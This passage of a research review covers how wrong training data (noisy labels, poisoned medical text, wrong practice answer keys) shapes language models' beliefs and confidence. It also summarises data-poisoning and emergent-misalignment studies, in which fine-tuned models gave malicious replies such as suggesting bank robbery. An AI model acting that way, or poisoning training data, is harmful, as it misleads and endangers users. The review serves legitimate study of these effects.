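The theory fits these numbers well. If a random fifth of the test labels had also been wrong, the model trained with 20% noise would have matched roughly 0.8 × 83.5 = 67% of them, and its mean confidence was 71%. The same calculation gives 78% at 10% noise, where mean confidence was 82%, and 47% at 40% noise, where it was 54%. Chance matches with wrong labels would raise these estimates a little. The model was therefore still slightly overconfident, like the clean model, when measured against labels as noisy as its training labels. It seems underconfident only when the test labels are correct. Random noise also has the same average effect on the training targets as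 label smoothing, which Huang and colleagues recommend for reducing overconfidence.

At a rate of 20%, confusable-pair noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and random noise lowered it by 3.4. Mean confidence was almost the same in the two runs, so the model trained on confusable-pair noise was less underconfident only because it was wrong more often. Khan and Misri did not train Laya on 40% confusable-pair noise, but they did train a much simpler classifier that relies on word and character patterns. Its accuracy fell by 35.1 points, compared with 19.5 with 40% random noise. If Laya's accuracy fell in a similar way, it could become overconfident again, as theory predicts for an error that nears a majority.

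Each noisy result comes from a single training run. Four clean runs had similar accuracy, but pairs of them gave different answers to 9.5% of the items on average. For 10% random noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so a small loss is possible. The researchers also used the test items to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the harm from noise that uses those options.

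After training, Laya's software adjusts a "temperature", a number that divides the model's raw scores, so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a held-back part of the training data. A higher temperature lowers confidence. In the noisy runs, the held-back part also contained wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right appears to be right only 80% of the time, and the software lowers the model's confidence to match. Khan and Misri can't say how much of the underconfidence came from this step and how much from the training.

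Wrong labels at this final step alone can have a large effect. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a system that withholds a vision model's claims when their scores fall below a threshold. Randomly flipping 15% of the labels used to set the threshold raised the system's abstention rate from 25% to 77%, with no change to the vision model. The paper warns that systematic errors could instead make the threshold too permissive. Similarly, if a developer tuned a chatbot's confidence on practice items, random errors in the answer keys would make the chatbot too hesitant, while the same mistake repeated across many keys could make it too sure.

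Repetition can harm calibration even when no labels are corrupted. When Khan and Misri trained Laya on 143 examples for 54 passes instead of four, ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points, with no significant gain in accuracy. With 564 examples and 20 passes, it rose from 5.3 to 13.1. This agrees with the prediction that repeated fine-tuning on a small set of items harms calibration. An experiment with a small set of miskeyed items would therefore need a control group trained just as long on correct ones.

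### Tiny shares, and tests that miss them

False material can matter even when it makes up far less than 10% of a whole training set. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues (2025), which simulated an attack that planted medical misinformation in a popular dataset for training language models. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false material made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while performance on standard language benchmarks did not change.

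This doesn't conflict with Laya's tolerance of 10% random noise, because the frequency argument concerns the texts on one question, not the whole training set. If a reporting deadline for a small profession appears on ten pages and is wrong on six, most of the texts on that question are wrong, even though six pages are a tiny fraction of the web. Deliberate misinformation is also likely to repeat the same claims, so its errors are shared rather than random. Errors in practice material aren't deliberate, but copying between guides could have a similar effect on a narrow topic.

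Tian and Rizoiu's truthful twins, control models trained on true statements, show that general benchmarks are insensitive to false training data and can easily mislead. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than it had originally. The model trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two was well within chance. Without that control, a researcher might have blamed the falsehoods for the drop.

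In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues attribute a sharp fall on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to the false text, saying that a control model trained on true text declined much less. Their numbers don't support this for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its score averaged 0.12 to 0.16 below the original after training on false text, and the control ended up 0.15 to 0.17 below, so the continued training itself probably caused most of the fall.

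### Model size and training stage

Larger models did better against random errors in Krestnikov's experiments, though not steadily. On the main set of problems, only the 86-million-parameter models favoured the right answer, while on the second set the preference appeared at 12 million parameters. Part of the small models' failure comes from the measure. A 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on right answers still gave more than a third of the probability to wrong ones, because it had not learned the arithmetic. Model design may also matter. At about 415 million parameters, an older design reached 51.2% against random errors and a newer one reached 56.8%.

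Larger models were no better at resisting one consistent false rule, up to 3.08 billion parameters. Churina and colleagues likewise found no steady gain in resistance between 0.5 and 7 billion. Tian and Rizoiu did find that resistance grew with size in the guessing game, where false training raised wrong picks by 14.4 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by only 3.1 in one six times as large. But both models almost always gave the false capital when asked directly. A larger model may have more related knowledge to draw on when it uses a fact, without being any better at rejecting the false statement itself. Today's leading models are much larger than any of these, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them.

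The stage of training has a clearer effect. A model trained from scratch on equal amounts of truth and shared error showed no preference between them. Qwen2.5 had already learned the facts, and at a false share of 50% it gave the planted answer in about 30% of responses, which suggests that earlier training offers some protection. Fine-tuning results vary. Laya tolerated 10% random noise, but *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a "dramatic drop" in GPT-4o's performance when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. The two results concern very different kinds of mistake, because GPT-4o writes full answers and subtle errors did the most harm.

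Later training may change how confidently a model states what it has learned. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made the model more confident. A model that was 60% sure of a wrong deadline after pretraining might therefore state it with much more certainty once it is a finished chatbot. Krestnikov, Churina and colleagues, and Khan and Misri all stopped before this later training. Tian and Rizoiu cite earlier work in which some planted effects survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

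## Experiments on which sources and styles models believe

On the web, a rule about data breaches may appear in a statute, a law firm's guide, a quiz page or a forum post. Under the frequency argument, all of these count equally. But wrong practice material might do little harm if models gave less weight to poor sources, or more harm than its share of the text suggests if they gave extra weight to anything that reads like a textbook. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training models on texts that differ in style, source or labelling. In these experiments, a model "believes" a text if it later answers as though the text were true.

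### Formal and informal texts

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of details (birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer). They wrote five short biographies using one set in one style, such as a newspaper report, and five using the other set in another style, such as a social media post. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all the biographies. Because the people don't exist, the model had no prior knowledge of them.

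They then took *N* pairs of short, plain sentences, with one version of a fact in each, and checked which sentence the model found more probable. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of pairs that A's version won:

$$\mathrm{Pr}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[p(s_A^{(i)}) > p(s_B^{(i)})\bigr]$$

Here $s_A^{(i)}$ and $s_B^{(i)}$ are the two sentences in pair *i*, and the bracket equals 1 when A's sentence is more probable. A model unaffected by style would score 50%.

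| Styles in conflict | Average score for the first style | Birth dates only | Employers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
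| Social media and novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

Formal styles beat informal ones, but only modestly. Against social media, the newspaper style won about 11 more facts in every 100 than an even split would give. The score counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it doesn't show how confident the model was.

The overall preference for newspapers over novels seems more dependable than any pattern among the types of fact. Birth dates account for much of the effect, but when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the newspaper's advantage on birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%. Its advantage on degree subjects rose from 63.7% to 83.5%, and the average barely changed. The birth-date result may therefore not mean that numbers such as deadlines are especially sensitive to style.

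Three other models of about the same size also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Li and colleagues tested two of them in Chinese. Within the Pythia family of models, the preference grew with size.

For practice material, the tie between newspapers and scientific reports may matter as much as the cases where one style won. A statute and a well-edited explanation are both formal, so style probably wouldn't help a model choose the statute. Style could even work against corrections, because a candidate who notices a wrong answer key may post the correction in a hasty forum comment full of abbreviations and typing errors. If the results carry over, the model would tend to favour the well-written mistake over that comment. However, Li and colleagues did not test exam explanations, and the misspellings they used were extreme ("hiyer edukashun").

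### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal texts because such texts usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began some biographies of made-up people with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some of these people, they added biographies with no named source, which agreed with one group of newspapers more often than with the other. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, so only the newspapers' track record could help it choose between them.

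When the two groups had equal support, the preference score stayed near 50%. When one group had more support, the model favoured that group's version of the remaining people's lives too. It could even learn a rule based on issue numbers, in which issues of the same newspaper numbered below 1,000 had more support than later ones.

Fine-tuning could also change the model's existing preference. After training on data in which newspapers and novels agreed equally often with the other biographies, the model no longer preferred newspapers. When nine times as many biographies supported the novels as the newspapers, it preferred novels.

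Agreement among texts is a useful guide to truth when most of them are right, but it misleads when they share an error. If many practice sites copy the 72-hour mistake from one another, their agreement makes both the mistake and the sites seem more reliable. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining, so their explanation of where the original preference came from is still a hypothesis.

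### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used tags that had no meaning before training. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases. Each "definition" consisted of a random tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate question-and-answer pairs used only the alias. For example, one asked what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

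In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always matched the answers and definitions with a second tag never did, so the tags distinguished a reliable source from an unreliable one. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

The model nevertheless did better on later questions about aliases that had come with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from new text. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh random tags, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for. The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Across smaller and larger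 versions, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers expected this because the task relies on knowing facts about famous people.

*Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar result with named sources. It fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources, along with examples that matched one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers in every condition.

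These results offer some hope that a model could learn to discount a bad practice site, though the unreliable tag in the main experiment was always wrong, and practice sites are rarely that bad. The researchers also tested imperfect tags, with the reliable tag right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag wrong for 95%. The model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. It absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones.

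Experts judged only about 1.4% of MMLU's answer keys to be wrong. A practice site with that error rate would be more reliable than the 95% tag, so a model that learned to trust the site might also absorb its occasional mistakes more readily.

A model may not heavily discount material from an unfamiliar site either. On direct questions about who an alias was, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which reversed when they combined the two stages.

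They also warn that they used only toy datasets. The effect weakened as they increased the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) and practically disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. General performance also fell, so the cause is unclear. Nobody appears to have repeated either this experiment or Li and colleagues' on today's largest models.

### Junk data and source markers

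Low-quality text can also do harm by crowding out better text, even when it doesn't contradict anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge they stored. The models stored about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in different wordings, and about two when it appeared 1,000 times.

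The researchers then added "junk" biographies, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. These were drawn from 100 million other people, so many that most appeared less than once on average. The model was still trained on every useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million.

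Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, or about 50 million bits in this example. The researchers did not explain the token to the model, but it could learn during training that useful text followed the token, much as it might with the name of a reliable website.

Longer training also helped. With 300 exposures to each useful fact and no marker, the model's capacity was a third of what it had been with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding the marker restored capacity to that no-junk level.

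This result is easy to misapply to practice material, because the junk wasn't false. It was useless only because the model rarely saw the same fact again. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead filled seven-eighths of the text with many variations on the lives of just 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without the added text. Thousands of pages repeating the 72-hour mistake would resemble this repetitive text more than the junk. They would take up little of the model's capacity, and the model would learn the mistake well.

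A source marker could even make a model more likely to believe a site with wrong answers if the model takes repetition as a sign of value. The model would then treat a widely copied question bank as a rich source of knowledge, whether or not its answers were right.

Developers can add markers to real web pages by putting each page's URL before its text. This idea dates back at least to a 2019 model called CTRL, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applied it to pretraining on a modern scale. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs on 60 billion tokens matched the test results of a model trained without them on 100 billion. Adding a score for educational quality, or labels for topic and format, made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained enough.

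These experiments measured how quickly models learned, not whether they rejected false claims. A model that learns faster could also learn a site's mistakes faster. The first test would be whether URLs make a model less likely to repeat an error that appears only on unreliable sites.

### Documents labelled as false

An explicit warning should be much easier for a model to use than a random tag or a URL. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such warnings on Llama 3.3 70B, ten times the size of Li and colleagues' main model. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook extracts, and fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from believable, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to "egregious", such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

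In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic text intended to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which parts were false. When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and recognised the text as false. Yet after training on the same documents, models believed the plausible facts about as strongly as they did without the notice. Slocum and colleagues describe this effect as "little to no impact" and show the exact sizes only in a chart. The notices reduced belief only in the egregious facts.

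In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues found similar behaviour in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on documents about fabricated events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres. The documents repeatedly stated that the story was false, and the model treated it as false when given the documents in a prompt. After fine-tuning, however, the model answered a broad range of questions as if Sheeran had won.

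The news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that models also believed false claims when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Supplying the right answer in the documents helped more, reducing the belief rate to an average of 39.9% across six claims, which is still high for documents that included the correction.

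A likely explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the false words even when they follow a notice that they are false. The model could learn to produce the claim only after such a notice, but nothing in these documents penalises it for producing the claim elsewhere. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, by contrast, the questions repeatedly contradicted the definitions tagged as unreliable, yet the model still absorbed some of the false definitions.

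Slocum and colleagues used far more text than a single wrong answer key is likely to generate. Models typically came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. But for the more plausible facts, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times did not weaken the effect, and this resembles fine-tuning on a small question bank.

The more probable a false answer was before training, the more readily the model adopted it, and this prior probability explained close to 60% of the variation on most measures. In the GDPR example, "72 hours" is a real deadline for a closely related duty, so a model would probably assign it a fairly high probability even before training.

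Models use source labels in a prompt, though not always sensibly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information and found that the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added wrong hints to multiple-choice questions. Gemma followed 1.3% of them when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% when it described the source as 90% reliable. For Claude, the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%. But *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen moved towards a hinted answer even when the prompt described the hint's source as 0% reliable.

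A chatbot that looks up the law may therefore make some use of the difference between an official site and a quiz page. The same chatbot answering from memory would rely on what it learned in training, and in Slocum and colleagues' experiments the warning had little effect on what models learned.

### Labelling doubtful material instead of deleting it

A developer who suspects that a practice site contains errors could keep its pages and add a warning, such as "this answer key may be wrong". The experiments offer little support for this plan. Both studies used far more definite warnings, which still did not stop models from believing plausible claims, the kind that wrong practice material usually contains.

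Marking good text has better support. Allen-Zhu and Li put the token on the useful biographies in their experiment, not on the junk. They say that marking junk also works if every piece gets a unique token, but they consider this impractical because junk comes from so many websites. For regulatory material, a developer might mark official legislation and regulators' guidance. The marker could also be useful after training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes earlier systems in which users could steer a model by putting a source name or a high quality score in the prompt.

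The marker probably has to come before the text. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups of newspapers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found no effect on answers to their direct questions when the tag came last.

Slocum and colleagues did keep a model from adopting false claims by using a label that went further than a warning. They turned the documents into chats and added an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as if it believed the false facts. They suggest that the training had changed a role the model could play rather than its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective on documents that weren't formatted as chats, and most web pages enter training without chat formatting.

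In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues used another label, a meaningless prefix before each document that the model was not trained to predict. The prefix made the model mention the false fact less often in unrelated conversations but had little effect on whether it believed the fact when asked. A developer who judged such a label by how often the model volunteered the mistake would overestimate how well the label worked.

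Deleting the page avoids these problems but also removes its correct answers, which usually far outnumber the wrong ones. Replacing the wrong sentence with the right one would keep them. Adding a correction next to the mistake is riskier, because models in Mayne and colleagues' study still partly believed fabricated claims that had been corrected this way.

### Explanations and confident wording

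The invented GDPR item contains a wrong key and a confident explanation. It is unclear whether the explanation makes a model more likely to learn the mistake or more certain of it, because no published experiment appears to have compared training on a wrong answer alone with training on the same answer plus an explanation. No experiment appears to have compared hedged and confident versions of the same wrong training text either. This is the largest gap in the evidence on exam-preparation material, because explanations and a confident manner distinguish it from other wrong text.

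The nearest evidence on explanations comes from Slocum and colleagues' attempts to improve their documents. They started with poor ones, full of vague passages, inconsistencies and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief in the false fact rose substantially when they made the documents state it more directly or match a detailed background story more consistently. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. A practice explanation is usually direct and consistent with the answer key, so it has the two features that raised belief most.

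Training on many kinds of document produced about as much belief in the false fact on direct questions as training on paraphrases of one text. But it made the model use the false fact far more in related tasks and calculations. If exam explanations work similarly, an answer key alone might be enough to teach the model to answer "72 hours" to one question, while varied explanations might also affect its advice on how to plan for a breach.

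Explanations may also give a model arguments for its mistake. When another model challenged the false beliefs over several turns, Slocum and colleagues' models often defended them with details from the training documents. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles lowered belief only slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. But every document in these experiments supported the false fact in some way, and the experiments didn't compare such documents with bare answers.

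Slocum and colleagues' results on credibility are harder to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues. They replaced the people and institutions in their documents with well-known ones or believable fictional ones, or removed them, and saw no difference in belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but this edit changed more of the text. Li and colleagues' model saw two conflicting versions in equal numbers, so a small preference could decide between them, whereas all of Slocum and colleagues' documents about a fact agreed. Prestige may therefore matter mainly when the training texts are closely divided.

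Tian and Rizoiu ran the closest experiment on wording. In their training posts about the Australian bushfires, they separately varied the number of people and the description of what had happened to them. Misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that police had arrested people for arson, even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. However, this wording changed what the posts claimed, not how confidently they claimed it.

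Other studies changed the confidence of the wording only in prompts. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to questions and found that accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the phrase. They also found that, in text from question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. A hedge in web text is therefore not a clear sign that the answer is poor.

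*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding "possibly" to test statements improved calibration fairly consistently. But adding "certainly" made two instruction-tuned Gemma models less overconfident, the opposite of the expected effect. People respond more predictably to confident language. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which it increased readers' trust even in wrong answers.

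Theory suggests that hedged wording would protect a model less than it protects a reader. Suppose every text on a question contains the phrase "probably 72 hours". A model that matched these texts would give the phrase the probability

$$P(\text{probably}) \times P(\text{72 hours} \mid \text{probably}),$$

and both factors would be close to 1. The hedge doesn't lower the second factor, so the model would be almost certain of the wrong number while describing it as probable. Confident texts would teach the same number without the "probably". On this account, the tone of practice material mainly affects the confidence that a model expresses in words, while agreement between texts determines its probabilities.

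Tone could also affect the probabilities if a model had learned from text on many topics that hedged claims are more often wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that such learning is possible, but the effect might be small.

Developers can also deliberately teach a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own answers, each followed by a label from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The method can include wrong answers with low-confidence labels, but the paper warns that this may reduce accuracy and limits how many to use. The labels are based on how often the model's answers are right, whereas someone who writes a wrong practice item doesn't know it is wrong.

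The invented GDPR page has nearly every feature that these experiments associate with models believing a text. Its sentences are formal and correctly spelled, its explanation directly supports its answer key, and its answer is plausible. It may also appear on a site that is right about almost everything else. A model could discount the page only because other texts contradict it, as the official text of Article 34 does in an equally formal style. The page's polish probably won't change the model's answer if most texts follow Article 34, but it might if they are evenly divided.

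Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of one model on a few hundred wrong regulatory items in four versions: the answer key alone, the key with a confident explanation, the key with a hedged explanation, and the key with irrelevant text of the same length. The last version would show whether explanations matter for their content or only because they add tokens. Each version would need a matching version with correct answers. Researchers could then measure accuracy, token probabilities and stated confidence on both the original questions and related ones that the training items did not cover.

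## Experiments that fine-tune models on wrong professional advice

Several teams have fine-tuned models on thousands of wrong answers to legal questions, mostly to study how this changes the models' behaviour rather than their knowledge. The interest began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated topics emergent misalignment.

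In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight fields: law, personal finance, health, education, careers, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each query, and the team fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers.

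In one legal query, someone in Virginia asks whether the police could get their DNA data from an ancestry test. The correct answer explains that testing companies typically require a subpoena or court order, and that the federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurance but not life insurance. The obviously wrong answer says the police have unrestricted access. The subtly wrong one says they can't get the data even with a search warrant, and that the federal law covers every kind of insurance. Like the error in the invented GDPR item, the insurance error applies a real rule to a case it doesn't cover.

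### The effect on conduct

The researchers then asked each model 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model grade the replies for malice and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. All the wrong-advice sets produced similar rates of misaligned replies, higher than the rate from insecure code. The correct-advice sets did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues give the rates for individual fields, including law, only in a chart.

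Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm on average than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because the team discarded absurd replies and sampled new ones, and the models trained on obvious errors produced more absurd replies.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. In their account, wrong advice is more likely to come from a reckless or malicious character, so training on it strengthens that character, along with its other bad habits. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened this pattern in the original model, the loss fell on every wrong-advice set, as their explanation predicts.

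Strengthening this pattern made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less factual. Its answers became less factual when a different pattern, linked to sarcasm, was strengthened. A model's score for malicious conduct is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether its answers about the law are correct.

The team varied the share of wrong answers only for health advice and code. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona pattern became more active at 5%, before the replies showed any misalignment.

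### The effect on legal answers

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong advice. A language model then graded the quality of the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new legal questions. A separate test examined how the models behaved on unrelated questions.

| Wrong share of legal training data | Type of error | Poor or dangerous legal answers | Malicious replies to unrelated questions |
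|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Obvious | 90 of 100 | 29.7% |
| 90% | Subtle | 85 of 100 | 46.5% |
| 75% | Obvious | 41 of 100 | 2.3% |
| 75% | Subtle | 10 of 100 | 0% |
| 50% | Obvious | 8 of 100 | 0% |
| 50% | Subtle | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| 10% | Obvious | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| 10% | Subtle | 1 of 100 | 0% |

These figures don't support the paper's claim of a "dramatic drop" at 10% wrong data, at least for law. The number of answers graded "excellent" fell from 78 for the original GPT-4o to nine with either kind of error. But the number was similar, at six, when half the data was wrong, so the wrong examples probably didn't cause most of the fall. Fine-tuning itself may have made the answers plainer. A model fine-tuned only on correct advice would have shown whether it did, but the paper uses the original GPT-4o as its "100% correct" case.

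Legal answers worsened little until wrong advice made up most of the training data. This fits the earlier results on random errors, since the wrong answers presumably contained many different mistakes.

The gap between obvious and subtle errors at 75% is hard to interpret, because subtle errors may have done less damage or the grader may have missed some of them. The paper's conduct figures for health are also identical to those for finance, which is a reason to treat its results with caution.

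In one of the paper's examples, after training on legal advice, 90% of it subtly wrong, GPT-4o said that US patent priority still goes to the first person to invent. The United States now gives priority to the first to file, so the model stated a superseded rule with full confidence.

### False answers on other subjects

Fine-tuning on wrong advice in one field can also make a model less truthful in others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including OpenAI's set of obviously wrong legal answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. They tested the models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including false answers to general-knowledge questions.

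If a model gave false answers at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A model that went from 20% false answers to 52% would score 0.4, because it moved 40% of the way from its original rate to 100%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.41 on average over the datasets, and Ministral-3-14B scored 0.73. Llama lost only 1.7 points on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, which suggests that it had not simply become less capable. Ministral lost 6.7 points, so reduced capability may explain part of its score. The control models hardly changed across the eight behaviours.

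Domingues and colleagues wanted to measure how the effects of training spread to other subjects, so they removed any question from the field of the training data. This test therefore can't show how the legal advice affected the models' knowledge of law. The scores above are also averages over many kinds of training data, though a chart in the paper shows the results for the legal set alone.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored almost zero. These two also barely changed when the team trained them directly to make things up, so their low scores aren't good evidence that newer models resist wrong advice. The six other models scored between 0.48 and 0.995 on that check, which used only 23 questions. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.8 barely changed because their method, which trains a small set of added parameters, left too much of the network untouched.

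### Falsehoods that a model can recognise

A model may react differently to a wrong answer if it already knows the right one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this with harmless errors in mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had models write wrong answers, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level, with a set of correct answers as a control.

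Sports rules are the closest of these subjects to regulation, because a rulebook determines the correct answer. The instructions for writing wrong answers included suggestions to use the rule for a similar situation or slightly change a time limit, and the invented GDPR item contains this kind of error.

The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers in a training set, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. But the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd (one put the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico), so absurdity could explain some of the effect.

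A second experiment partly addressed this problem by changing one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts, the team built three training sets:

- The control set answered questions according to the true outcome.
- The "instructed-false" set came from a model told to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated falsehood, and never admit it.
- The "immersive-false" set came from a model given a coherent story in which the same falsehood was true.

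The researchers removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the new model saw only questions and answers. One fact was that the German Cannabis Act legalised recreational cannabis for adults, within limits, from April 2024. In the false version, parliament had rejected the act and recreational cannabis was still illegal.

Models trained on the true outcomes showed no rise in misalignment. Among those trained on the instructed-false sets, misalignment was highest where the model's internal activity still favoured the truth after training. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding an outlier about Pluto, and 0.77 on the other. The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It had usually shifted the model's internal activity further towards the false claim, so the model was no longer asserting something it internally represented as false.

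### Well-known and obscure rules

These results suggest that a wrong answer key could do a different kind of damage on a famous rule than on an obscure one, but the evidence covers only the first case. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and dropped the ones the original model didn't already know, all of which were events from after its training data ended. They compared falsehoods that the model disbelieved more and less strongly, but never trained it on one it had no way to recognise.

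In the first experiment, the fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free text but still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model reliably answers questions about Article 34 correctly, and developers then fine-tune it on the 72-hour mistake. It might answer "72 hours" in free text while giving "without undue delay" a probability of 80% on a multiple-choice test. An evaluator who used only that test would record a correct and fairly confident answer. Asking the question in free text as well would reveal the mistake.

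A model may never have learned the right deadline in a notification rule for a small profession. Nothing in its memory would then contradict the wrong answer key, so it might adopt the mistake in both formats. Its conduct might not change, because it wouldn't be asserting anything it disbelieved. This is an extrapolation, but it agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models more readily adopt false answers they already consider probable. Obscure rules are probably the greater danger for calibration, because the model could make the same confident error in both formats.

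Changes in the law complicate this distinction because a true update can contradict what a model has learned, just as a falsehood does. If the Digital Omnibus passes, correct practice items will give a deadline of 96 hours, while the model's earlier training data gives 72. The immersive results suggest that material explaining the reform might work better than practice items that only give the new number. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested false outcomes, not real updates.

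### From bad advice to practice material

People who write practice material usually make honest mistakes, whereas the wrong answers in these experiments came from models told to be wrong, and this difference may matter. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 naturally poor human answers to mathematics questions, and on insecure code from real projects. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned, and the toxic persona pattern was not very active. They don't rule out emergent misalignment from human errors, and did not test legal ones.

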